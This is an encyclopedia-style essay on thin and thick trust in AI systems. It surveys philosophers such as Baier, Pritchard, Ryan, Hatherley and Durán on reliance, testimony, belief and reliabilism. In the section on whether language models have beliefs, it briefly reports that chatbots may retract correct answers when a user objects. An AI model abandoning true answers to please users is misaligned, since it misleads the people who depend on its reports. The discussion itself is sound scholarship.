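# Thin and thick trust in AI systems, and the danger of accepting their answers uncritically

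## What thin trust and thick trust mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) systems as sources of information is a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief. Interest in it has grown because people now ask chatbots questions they once took to a doctor, a teacher or a reference book. Philosophers disagree over whether an AI system can deserve trust. Some hold that a person can rely on one, as on a thermometer, but cannot properly trust it. Others think that a good record justifies a modest kind of trust, or that a system could earn more than that by how it behaves. Still others place the trust with the companies, engineers and professionals behind the system.

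Part of the disagreement about trust in AI is over what "trust" means. Philosophers use the word for attitudes that range from a confident expectation to the bond between old friends, and they call the undemanding end thin and the demanding end thick. Thin trust is little more than justified reliance. Thick trust also involves expecting honesty, goodwill or a sense of responsibility, so it makes sense only towards someone or something capable of these.

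### Reliance without trust

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes relying on someone from trusting them, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. The paper uses a case like this. A client knows that her tax adviser is slapdash, but his boss regularly audits his work, so she hands over her papers and expects a correct return. She relies on him with good reason, but she does not trust him, because she knows that he is not trustworthy in this matter.

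Reliance here means acting or believing on the assumption that someone or something will perform as expected. A skydiver relies on a parachute to open, and a driver relies on a cold engine to start. Most philosophers think trust includes reliance, since it would be odd for a client to trust an adviser with her taxes but not rely on him to do them. However, she can rely on him without trusting him. If she is confident in him only because his boss audits his work, she would have no reason to keep using him once the audits stopped.

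The audits do not remove the need for trust either, because the client now has to trust the boss to actually read the returns. Putnam (1994), in *Making democracy work*, made the same point about the state: third-party enforcement of agreements works only if the third party is itself trustworthy.

The usual test for telling trust from reliance comes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later writers usually shorten this to say that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only lead to disappointment. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been late and perhaps cross, but he would not have let them down, because he never walked for their benefit.

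The test concerns the kind of complaint a person can make, not how often things go wrong or how badly. A parachute that fails does more damage than most broken promises, but nobody has a grievance against the parachute, though they may well have one against its manufacturer. Betrayal can also happen when nothing goes wrong. Pritchard points out that an informant who tries to lie but says something true by mistake has still betrayed the person who believed him. A friend who misses an appointment because she stopped to help at an accident has disappointed someone but hasn't betrayed them.

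According to Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. She asks the reader to imagine a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with no other shop may keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him careful, but this reliance is not trust. They trust him only to the extent that they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. Baier allows that trust and other kinds of reliance are usually mixed, and that the good will may be minimal. Her working definition of trust is accepting vulnerability to another person's ill will, or lack of good will, which the truster thinks possible but does not expect.

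Baier adds that trusting someone normally means leaving a particular thing in their care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. So even for Baier, good will is not enough. The person trusted must also understand what has been left in their care and where that responsibility ends.

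### The scale from thin to thick

Few philosophers accept Baier's answer unchanged, and the rival accounts differ mainly in how much they require of the trusted party. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, places them on a continuum. At the thin end, trust has little or no moral and emotional weight. The thicker the account, the more of this weight trust has, and the clearer it is that only agents who can take moral responsibility are fit to be trusted.

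The thinnest account of trust, which Koskinen calls "doxastic", is based only on belief. Trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it because one believes they will. This makes trust easy to assess and measure, since a belief about what someone will do can be well or badly founded like any other belief. Social scientists often work with something similar. Algan, in *Trust and social capital*, a chapter published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, argues for defining trust as a person's belief that another person or an institution will act in line with expectations of positive behaviour. In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta put a similar idea in terms of probability. By his definition, calling a person trustworthy means that the chance of his doing something beneficial is high enough for others to consider cooperating with him. Social Capital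 Research, a website on social networks and norms, quotes this definition with approval but has some reservations, mainly that people trust more than such a calculation would warrant, out of moral attachment.

Philip Nickel's entitlement account is close to a thin account of trust, but it adds a second belief. On his account, a person who trusts something believes both that it is worth relying on and that she is entitled to rely on it. The second belief distinguishes trusting something from thinking it a good bet. A gambler may think a horse worth backing without believing he is entitled to its winning, whereas a passenger who steps into a lift believes she is entitled to one that holds. Nickel intends his account to allow for trust in machines.

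Koskinen cites Russell Hardin and Katherine Hawley when discussing the continuum but does not say where their accounts belong on it. Judging by what those accounts require for trust, both fall in the middle.

Hardin, a political theorist, described trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that one person trusts another when she thinks he has his own reasons to take her interests seriously, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. A customer can trust a shopkeeper in this sense if she thinks he looks after his regulars in order to keep them, although Baier would call most of this reliance rather than trust. Hardin argued that this undemanding notion of trust explains more, because it can account for how cooperation and social institutions start among people who have no particular affection for one another.

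On Hawley's account, trusting a person to do something involves believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. This explains why not relying on someone is different from distrusting her, which simpler accounts miss. Pritchard, drawing on Hawley, notes that a man who does not rely on somebody to collect his mail while he is away does not thereby distrust her. If she never agreed to collect it, her failure to do so does not count against her. The same applies to Kant's neighbours, because he had not agreed to keep time for them.

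Karen Jones sets a still stricter condition. In her 2012 account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act, and that reason is strong enough to move her. This condition is meant to exclude people who keep a commitment for reasons unrelated to whoever depends on it, such as fear of a fine or because the errand was on their way. On Koskinen's reading, only someone who can be moved by moral considerations, such as good will, conscientiousness or integrity, can meet it.

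Koskinen describes Baier's goodwill account as particularly thick because it emphasises feeling as well as morality. Koskinen's example of trust with this emotional load is trust between friends, which contrary evidence does not easily shake. The argument for such a thick account comes from the poisoned shop example: people can still rely on one another's habits, fear and self-interest after trust has gone, so trust must have been reliance on something else.

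The six accounts give different verdicts when applied to the slapdash adviser and then to a weather app on a golfer's phone. The verdicts below are inferences from what each account requires, and the philosophers might disagree with one or two.

| Account | Does the client trust the audited adviser? | Can the golfer trust the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | Yes. She believes that he will produce a correct return. | Yes, in versions that cover things as well as people. |
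| Nickel: entitlement | Yes, if she also believes that she is entitled to rely on him. | Yes, on the same terms. |
| Hardin: encapsulated interest | Doubtful. He wants to satisfy his boss, and may not care whether this client stays. | No. An app has no interests. |
| Hawley: commitment | Doubtful. He promised to do the job well, but she counts on the audits and not on his promise. | No. An app has undertaken nothing. |
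| Jones: responsiveness | No. The audits move him, and her dependence on him does not. | No. |
| Baier: goodwill | No. Her reasons for relying on him would survive his complete indifference to her. | No. |

People as well as machines can be the object of thin trust. The adviser is one example on the two thinnest accounts, and many dealings with professionals probably involve nothing thicker. Hardin's account and the thicker ones require an agent with interests, commitments or motives, so whether an AI system could deserve that sort of trust depends on whether it has any of these. On Nickel's account or a thinner one, it depends on how the system performs and what users are entitled to expect. Two people who hold different accounts of trust can therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree on whether anyone should trust it.

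Accounts of trust can also be sorted by features other than moral weight. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can take toward a map as easily as toward a friend, so trust in his sense can be thin or thick.

Pritchard distinguishes "object trust" from "interpersonal trust". Object trust is the trust people have in devices and instruments, and it is largely reliance. Interpersonal trust is trust in a person, which requires more than reliance and which the person can betray. Object trust corresponds to thin trust and interpersonal trust to thick trust, but Pritchard's terms classify trust by what receives it, while "thin" and "thick" classify it by what the truster expects. The two classifications usually match, but chatbots are harder to classify. They are technology, which suggests object trust, yet their makers designed them to converse in a way that invites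 people to treat them as persons. Pritchard accepts that many users do trust chatbots interpersonally. Whether they should is a separate question, because someone can feel thick trust towards a thing that merits only thin trust, or none. Philosophers who ask about trustworthiness are asking this second question, since trustworthiness is the property that makes trust well placed, whether or not anyone extends it.

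### An older use of the same words

Sociologists and political scientists use "thick" and "thin" trust in another sense. In the usual definitions, given by Social Capital Research, thick trust holds between people who know each other well and rests on reputation and experience, while thin trust extends to strangers and rests on general beliefs and dispositions. Thick trust in this sense is also called "particularised" or "relational" trust, and thin trust "generalised" or "social" trust.

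The political scientist Robert Putnam made the distinction between thin and thick trust familiar in *Bowling Alone* (2000), his book on the decline of American clubs and associations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Bowling with Strangers*, a review of the book, quotes his phrase "thin trust in the anonymous other" and contrasts it with the "thick trust" that people have in those close to them. Putnam was concerned with thin trust, which, according to the review, grew in the United States from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s and then began a long decline.

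This usage rests on an older question about why people cooperate when nobody forces them to. *Trust* (Gambetta, 1988), a collection of essays by philosophers and social scientists, opens with a chapter on this question by the philosopher Bernard Williams. He lists four motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest in the particular case, a positive view of cooperation as such, and a positive view of friendly relations. The slapdash adviser acts on fear of sanctions. Regard for friendly relations is much closer to what Baier has in mind, and it fits best among people who already know each other. In another chapter, *Three Ironies in Trust*, Hawthorn (1988) starts from Williams's class of motives that belong to individuals without being selfish to explain why trust that is both widespread and lasting is hard to create.

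Trust can be thin in Putnam's sense but thick in the philosophers' sense, which is easy to miss because thick trust among friends is thick in both. In one of Baier's examples, a traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by the way to the station. The trust is very thin in Putnam's sense, because the two have never met and will not meet again. It is fairly thick in the philosophers' sense, because the traveller counts on the passer-by not to misdirect her, and to admit it if he does not know the way. If he sends her the wrong way for fun, he has wronged her. Hired professionals are often in the passer-by's position. Robbins (2016) remarks in *What is Trust?* that when people consult a neurosurgeon or hire a divorce lawyer, trust is present along with the possibility of deceit and betrayal, and the surgeon may well be a stranger.

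Kant's neighbours show the opposite combination. Their confidence came from years of watching him in particular, which fits how social scientists describe thick trust. In the philosophical sense, it was barely trust, because it did not depend on his good will.

The two scales even run in opposite directions in one respect. Social Capital Research describes trust in strangers as based more on norms, morals and faith in others than on information about specific individuals. So the social scientists' thin trust can have considerable moral content, while the philosophers' thin trust has almost none. Not all social scientists emphasize faith, however. In *Trust in Society*, Cook introduces Toshio Yamagishi's view that trust rests on social intelligence, which allows people to judge the risk of dealing with strangers who might offer useful opportunities.

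The difference matters when the terms are applied to AI. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year may feel as at ease with it as with an acquaintance. In Putnam's vocabulary, this familiarity would push her trust towards the thick end, but by itself it gives her no reason to credit the chatbot with honesty or good will. Discussions of whether AI deserves thick trust use the philosophers' sense of the term, so familiarity does not settle them.

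### Testimony and dependence on other people's knowledge

The passer-by who gives directions is offering testimony. In epistemology, testimony means one person telling another that something is so, treated as a source of the hearer's belief. It includes lessons, news reports, gossip and a doctor's diagnosis, not only statements in court. Most of what anyone knows about the past, distant places or the inside of their own body came from testimony. No one has time to check everything personally, and few would be competent to do it.

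Epistemic dependence means needing another person's word or work for a belief that one cannot fully check oneself. Koskinen credits John Hardwig, who wrote about it in 1985 and 1991, with starting the current discussion of epistemic dependence in science. Hardwig began with research that no single person could have done. Each member of the team contributes a part and accepts the rest, so no member has the full justification for the result. Either only the group knows the result, or an individual can know something even though trust in colleagues replaces part, often a large part, of her own evidence. Hardwig thought that in both cases a good deal of knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of people.

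The dependence comes in degrees. A chemist who accepts another chemist's measurement could repeat it if she had a free week, but a biologist who accepts a statistician's model may lack the training to check it, however much time she has. In her work on research groups, Susann Wagenknecht uses the term "opaque epistemic dependence" for situations like the biologist's.

Koskinen uses such cases to argue that the trust among scientists has to be fairly thick. A scientist in the biologist's position depends on her colleague's competence. She also depends on him not to invent data, work with blatant carelessness or steal her ideas, and to weigh the risks of error in a way she could accept. He could betray her on any of these points. This is still not the trust that friends have in each other. Scientists train one another, review one another's papers and document their work so that others can check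 it, all to need as little trust as possible. They still need some, because reviewers also have to be honest and thorough, just as the client's confidence in her tax return came to depend on the boss. This is why Koskinen worries about scientists depending opaquely on AI tools, which cannot take responsibility for anything.

People outside science depend on others in the same way, and they too can check some of a chatbot's answers more easily than others. Anyone who asks for the capital of Australia can quickly look it up elsewhere. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can perhaps call a pharmacist, but she probably cannot assess the pharmacology herself. If she accepts the chatbot's answer, she depends on it much as the biologist depends on the statistician, except that the biologist is relying on a person.

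A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes its answers, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers first adjust its internal numbers using huge amounts of human writing until it predicts well how passages continue. They then train it further to produce replies that people rate as helpful or that tests can mark as correct. To answer a question, the program selects a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many products also let the model search the web or run calculations while it answers, but the basic process has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the facts.

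Strictly speaking, testimony requires someone who is telling us something. AI-generated text reads like testimony, and it may be true far more often than what a passer-by would say on the same subject. Pritchard still classes AI systems with thermometers, because he thinks that a system trained to mimic human reasoning does not believe, or even understand, the text it produces.

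## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Philosophers who hold this view usually accept that people can rely on AI systems, often with good reason, as they can on an accurate thermometer. But they reject thick trust in AI, because an AI system has no honesty or goodwill to offer. In their view, someone who trusts a chatbot in this way makes a category mistake by treating it as a kind of thing it is not, as if she had asked what the number seven weighs. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) quotes an early statement of the view by Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt, who wrote in 2019 that applying trust to AI "is a category error".

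The fullest versions of the argument came a year later, in response to the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The guidelines called for trustworthiness in the technology itself, as well as in the designers, organisations and social arrangements around it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objected to including the technology, and Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) made a similar objection about medicine. Ryan and Hatherley both prefer the term "reliable AI". Hatherley notes that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had suggested much the same.

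### From what trust requires to what AI lacks

Hatherley begins with two people who each depend on somebody else. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month and come home at seven, and his plan depends on her doing it again. Brendan has a painful chronic illness. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment with Dr Smith, who has supported him through it for 15 years. Both men are confident, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. Put together, Hatherley's argument and Ryan's run as follows:

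1. One person can rely on another without trusting them, as Stan relies on Jane.
2. Trust therefore needs something besides confident reliance. The main candidates are a motive, such as goodwill towards the person who trusts, and an obligation whose neglect would deserve blame.
3. An AI system has no motives of this kind, because nothing matters to it.
4. An AI system cannot bear an obligation. If a diagnostic system misses an illness and the patient dies, people may blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, but blaming the software would make no sense.
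5. So whichever candidate is correct, AI lacks what turns reliance into trust.
6. Someone who claims to trust an AI system either means that she relies on it or has mistaken it for something else.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by comparing AI against five conditions for trust. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes that he is competent, and is vulnerable if he fails. He could also betray her, and she expects him to act from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship. AI easily meets the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can drive well, and she may get hurt if it crashes. But in Ryan's view AI doesn't meet the last two, because it can't betray her or act from goodwill or commitment.

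Ryan illustrates the point about betrayal with a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines riding in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, while his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He orders the robot to run a red light, but it refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but admits that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's programming left it no choice. The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because a human chauffeur who refused to run the light would not obviously have betrayed him either.

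The last step needs its own defence, because on the belief-only account confident reliance is trust. Ryan answers with a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter that is much like that of the audited tax adviser. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The belief-only account implies that they trust him, and Ryan concludes that it must be describing something other than trust. He adds Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to agree on whether to trust that person.

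These examples show that thick trust is more than prediction, but not that thin trust isn't trust. A defender of the belief-only account can still say that the women trust their employer thinly. The argument is therefore much stronger against thick trust in machines than against using the word "trust" for them.

Whether AI has motives depends on what a motive is. Ryan grants that developers might program motivational states into a machine, but he holds that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. Some of his reasoning fits language models less well, because he wrote about narrow AI, which developers build for specific tasks, and described any emotional reaction from it as a pre-defined response. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. His point about feeling still applies, since a model can generate a sympathetic message whether or not it feels anything, which makes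 the message poor evidence of goodwill. Russell Hardin's work also supports Hatherley's view, although Hardin requires less than goodwill for trust. Hardin wrote that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them.

Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. This goes a little far because, unlike the sun, a diagnostic system has a purpose, and a doctor can complain that it ought to have spotted the tumour. But the doctor needn't be blaming the system, just as people don't blame a lift when they say it ought to stop level with the floor.

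### One condition on a trustworthy informant

Anyone who thinks that trust requires neither goodwill nor obligation can reject Ryan's and Hatherley's arguments. Pritchard's argument assumes less. He leaves open what trust in people requires in general and considers only informants, the people from whom someone learns things. He therefore needs only one condition that a trustworthy informant must meet and AI cannot. He proposes that a trustworthy informant must believe that the information she presents is true.

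Liars break this condition, but most of what they tell people is also false, so they are a poor test of whether belief matters apart from accuracy. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) offers a better test, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because that is her job. She believes none of it and hides this from her pupils and colleagues. Lackey used the case for another purpose, to argue that people can learn something from a speaker who does not know it herself.

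It is unclear whether the teacher is lying. On some views, what she asserts as part of her job need not express her own beliefs, and she knows that the experts accept what she teaches. Pritchard says that her pupils can and should rely on her. He then imagines a pupil who gave up the creationism they were raised with because of her inspiring lessons, and who later discovers that she never believed what she taught. Pritchard expects such a pupil to feel betrayed, although everything the teacher taught was true. If he is right, an informant who deserves reliance can fail to deserve interpersonal trust simply because she does not believe what she presents.

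However, the pupil may feel betrayed because the teacher hid her opinion. If the teacher had told the class at the start that she would teach the textbook and keep her own views out of it, the pupil could hardly complain of betrayal, even though the teacher's beliefs would be the same. Some jobs consist of passing on claims without vouching for them. A court interpreter, for example, can be perfectly trustworthy while thinking the witness is a liar. The belief condition seems too strict for these cases.

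Loosening it would not help AI much, though, because a system with no beliefs cannot be sincere about anything. The interpreter and the candid teacher both sincerely believe that they are correctly conveying what the witness or the textbook means.

Pritchard regards the belief condition as minimal. A car salesman may notice that a customer is badly mistaken about the state of a car and say nothing. He has asserted nothing false, but the customer will feel betrayed when he finds out, so a full account would probably require a more active honesty. Even Hawley's account, which requires little in the way of motives, seems to include the belief condition, because an informant commits herself to the truth of what she asserts.

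The teacher fails the condition because she has beliefs about evolution but presents something else. According to Pritchard, generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, fails it because it does not understand its own output and so cannot present anything as something it believes. He says it is therefore not "in the market" for interpersonal trust. A user who feels betrayed by a chatbot is making a mistake, unlike the pupil, and Pritchard attributes this mistake to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read thought into humanlike output.

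### Whether language models have beliefs

Pritchard's argument depends on the premise that language models have no beliefs. His main reason is that they only mimic thought, and as evidence he cites a kind of error made by systems that describe images. Such a system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two look identical to a person and their pixels differ only slightly. He concludes that the system was never seeing what was in the pictures.

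Such errors show that the machine works differently from a person, but they do not by themselves show that it has no beliefs. People fall for optical illusions that would not affect a light meter, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs.

Pritchard describes a general consensus, with some dissent, that generative AI lacks genuine understanding, and he refers readers to a 2023 survey of the debate by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer. But that survey reports a 2022 poll in which 51 per cent of the 480 language-technology researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. The question was about what is possible, not about any existing model, but the result is hard to reconcile with a consensus.

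A better argument that language models lack beliefs is that their answers are unstable. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so however the question is worded, and she needs a reason to change her mind. A language model will write a case for either side of most questions on request, and its answers can shift with the wording or with a user's displeasure. Pritchard observes that chatbots usually retract a false statement as soon as a user points it out. This is weak evidence by itself, because a sensible believer would do the same. It is stronger evidence when a chatbot retracts a correct answer just as readily, because the user's objection then seems to have changed the answer without any evidence.

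On the other side, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) that training a model to predict text does not rule out beliefs, because keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict what people write. Similarly, natural selection favours reproduction and not true belief, but it produced animals with beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, and so far the evidence is poor. They tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and both failed in basic ways, for example when the sentences contained the word "not".

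Whether language models have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Some may have them if a belief is a state that carries information and guides behaviour across many situations. But if belief requires conscious understanding, nobody has shown that any of them has beliefs.

Having beliefs would not be enough to make chatbots trustworthy. A trustworthy informant must also say what it believes, but developers train chatbots to give replies that people rate highly, and these may differ from what the model internally treats as true. A model with beliefs might therefore resemble the creationist teacher. It would at least be a candidate for trust, and developers could try to correct its insincerity. Pritchard allows that future systems could qualify if they understood what they produce. He doubts that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, will qualify,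 because it is usually described as an extension of generative AI.

### The argument from what trust is for

One can also argue against trust in AI without settling what goes on inside it. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, draws on Karen Jones and the philosopher Thomas Simpson to ask what trust does for people. People need one another's help, which makes them vulnerable. But people, unlike the weather or cars, respond to others' expectations. If someone shares a secret with a friend and says "I'm counting on you", a trustworthy friend has an extra reason to keep it, so the trust itself lowers the risk.

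Al's blog post *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* applies this to everyday software. Trusting YouTube's algorithm does not improve its recommendations, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not change how it plans the next route. Since trust has no effect on these systems, Al would direct it towards the people who develop and use them.

The argument works well for recommendation and navigation software, and Al limits it to narrow AI. It is harder to apply to chatbots. If a user types that her job depends on the answer, the model computes its answer from text that includes those words, so they may change the result. Developers could also train a system to check its work more thoroughly when a user says she depends on it. Al might object that such a system reacts to words and is not moved by anyone's dependence, but that objection brings back the question of motives,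 which the argument seemed to avoid. If the purpose of trust is to make dependence less risky, a system that did better when people counted on it would serve that purpose, whatever its inner workings.

### Dogs, hospitals and distrust

One objection is that people say they trust dogs and courts, which are not persons, so perhaps they can trust AI too. Al replies that animals and institutions can respond to trust. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, he says, even if it delivered perfect care. A trustworthy dog also responds to its owner's trust, unlike a parrot that talks on command. Ryan is stricter. He can be disappointed if his dog tears up the couch, as he can be with a broken lift, but he thinks only full moral agents can betray him. He leaves open whether people trust organisations themselves or only the individuals in them.

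Ryan's answer rules out trust in machines more firmly, but it implies that many dog owners are wrong to think they can trust their dogs. Al's answer fits ordinary speech better. But if a dog can deserve trust, then trust doesn't require full moral agency, and a machine would only need to become responsive enough to deserve it.

Viehoff raises a different problem. If AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either. On Hawley's account, for example, people can distrust only someone who has a commitment to meet, and an AI system has none. A critic can then only decide not to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this matters when large companies make technology that is hard to understand, have aims that may differ from their users', and leave those users little choice. Anger and resentment can be useful to people in that position, and public distrust may push designers to do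 better. If philosophers succeeded in reserving trust for people, anyone who called a system untrustworthy could be told that the term does not apply to AI.

Ryan accepts part of this, saying that denying trust in AI is no reason to distrust it, since there are many ways of relying on things between trust and distrust. Users can also distrust the company behind the system. Viehoff argues similarly that someone who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone was trusting the engineer, not the phone. People who rely on a system warily can also do much of what distrustful people do, such as checking every answer.

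Pritchard avoids Viehoff's objection because he accepts that people trust objects in a thin sense. He can therefore call generative AI untrustworthy in that sense, and he does, on the separate ground that it could too easily be wrong. The objection mainly affects those who reserve the word "trust" for agents, because they lose a forceful way of complaining. Viehoff thinks this loss outweighs the risk of making people gullible about AI, but admits that the effects are hard to predict.

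### What survives if the dispute is about a word

Ryan uses "reliance" for what other philosophers call thin trust, so their disagreement may be only about a word. Viehoff thinks the disagreement is genuine, because rival accounts classify the same cases differently. If Kant's neighbours stopped checking whether he was on time, their unquestioning attitude would count as trust for Nguyen but not for Baier. The definitions therefore conflict, but both sides could still agree on everything that Kant and his neighbours did. Viehoff comes close to accepting this, since he treats the dispute as a choice between concepts and finds none clearly better.

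Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, accept that people now use the word "trust" for technology. They extend the term to artefacts by analogy, but treat trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental role.

Some definitions of trust carry practical risks. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, agree that people could trust a machine in Nguyen's unquestioning sense, as a climber trusts a rope, but they think this would be a bad goal because the people who deploy or regulate AI have no right to stop paying attention to what it does. Ryan and Al also fear that calling AI trustworthy will shift responsibility away from companies. The evidence for that is weak. Viehoff cites work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who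 thought they could assess AI for trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

Other differences between doctors and machines don't depend on terminology. If Brendan gets his diagnoses from a machine instead of Dr Smith, they may be more accurate, but he may lose someone who cares whether he is in pain. Hatherley thinks doctors will be obliged to defer to AI if it outperforms them, so he expects patients to lose some of this relationship even where human doctors remain.

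Thick trust also lets people draw conclusions from what an informant leaves out. If an honest pharmacist who knows a customer's other prescriptions hands over a cough medicine without comment, the customer can infer that she saw no problem with the combination, because she would have mentioned one. The customer can infer the same from a chatbot's silence only if there is evidence that it usually flags such problems.

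Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that a good record justifies less confidence in a machine than in a human expert. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI classifies her as ineligible. On their records alone, the AI's verdict is better justified, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs resist this conclusion because machines can make errors that no expert would make. In a famous example, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent probability.

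The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagines a man called Roger who makes similar errors. Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly, but occasionally he calls one a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that this mistake should make people doubt how well founded his correct answers were. Roger and the oncologist are invented, and the researchers altered the panda photograph on purpose, so none of these cases shows how common strange errors are in ordinary use. Such errors do make checks harder to plan, because a senior doctor knows roughly which mistakes to look for in a junior colleague's work but may not know which to look for in an AI system's.

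## The view that a good record justifies thin trust

Some philosophers think that a dermatologist who runs a photograph of a mole through an AI system needs only good evidence that the result is likely to be right to learn from the system. They can agree with Ryan and Hatherley that machines lack goodwill and obligations, but they think neither affects whether she may believe the result, so the trust they defend is thin.

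### From espresso machines to computer simulations

The view builds on process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not need to know how the process works or to have checked that it is reliable.

Goldman draws a comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and is still available tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and gives no reason to expect another.

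Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which calculate how something such as an epidemic would develop. A large simulation has far more steps than anyone could check. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if human limits prevent her from knowing them. If a person had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, nobody would be justified in believing a large simulation's predictions.

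Durán and Formanek answer that a researcher is justified in believing the result if a reliable simulation produced it, a position they call computational reliabilism. The researcher doesn't have to defend the simulation. But unlike Goldman, they require anyone who claims that it is reliable to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, some simulations of segregation start by distributing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results, however sound the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

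### Four sources of evidence, applied to a classifier

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable and expect much of their account to extend to other uses of computers. A useful test case is an image classifier that sorts close-up photographs of moles into benign and malignant.

The strongest source is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended, and validation compares its results with the world. Engineers could verify that the clinic's software prepares photographs the same way as the software they tested. They could validate the classifier by comparing its results with biopsies of moles whose photographs were not used in its training. Verification covers less here than in a simulation, because nobody has written equations linking pixels to cancer for the classifier to solve. Trust in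 the classifier therefore has to rest mostly on validation.

Robustness analysis tests whether models built in different ways give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher. The agreement suggests that the predicted timing does not come from a simplification peculiar to one model. Engineers could likewise train several mole classifiers with different designs and see whether they agree. But agreement can come from a shared fault. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside suspicious moles before photographing them, every classifier trained on such pictures may have learned to respond to rulers.

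The history of successes and failures covers techniques as well as finished systems. Programmers reuse methods that have worked and avoid those that have failed. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors led to overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, and its error messages were cryptic. For the mole classifier, the relevant history includes how similar systems have performed in clinics and which kinds of mole or skin they have misclassified.

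Experts contribute by choosing a model's assumptions and noticing when a result is implausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce. Dermatologists could decide which photographs are too poor to classify, and could investigate results that conflict with what they know.

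A classifier could have all four kinds of support. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) imagine a clinic whose classifier has roughly this support. The manufacturer publishes studies and documents how it maintains the system, and the clinic regularly compares the accuracy of the classifier alone, the dermatologists alone and the two working together. This imagined case illustrates what a good record would contain, but it isn't evidence of how many real clinics have one.

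### What a general chatbot lacks

A general chatbot has much less of this support. Its engineers can verify that the software runs as designed, but they have no specification that gives the correct answer to every question. They can validate it on exam questions or other tasks with known answers, but these tests cover only part of what people ask. A user may want a dosage, a summary of a contract and advice about her sister within the same hour, and nobody has defined an intended use narrow enough to validate as a whole.

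Robustness is easier to test, because anyone can reword a question or put it to several chatbots. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites several studies in which seemingly irrelevant features of the context affected language models' judgements. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between the two epidemic simulations, because companies train their models on much of the same text, including its errors.

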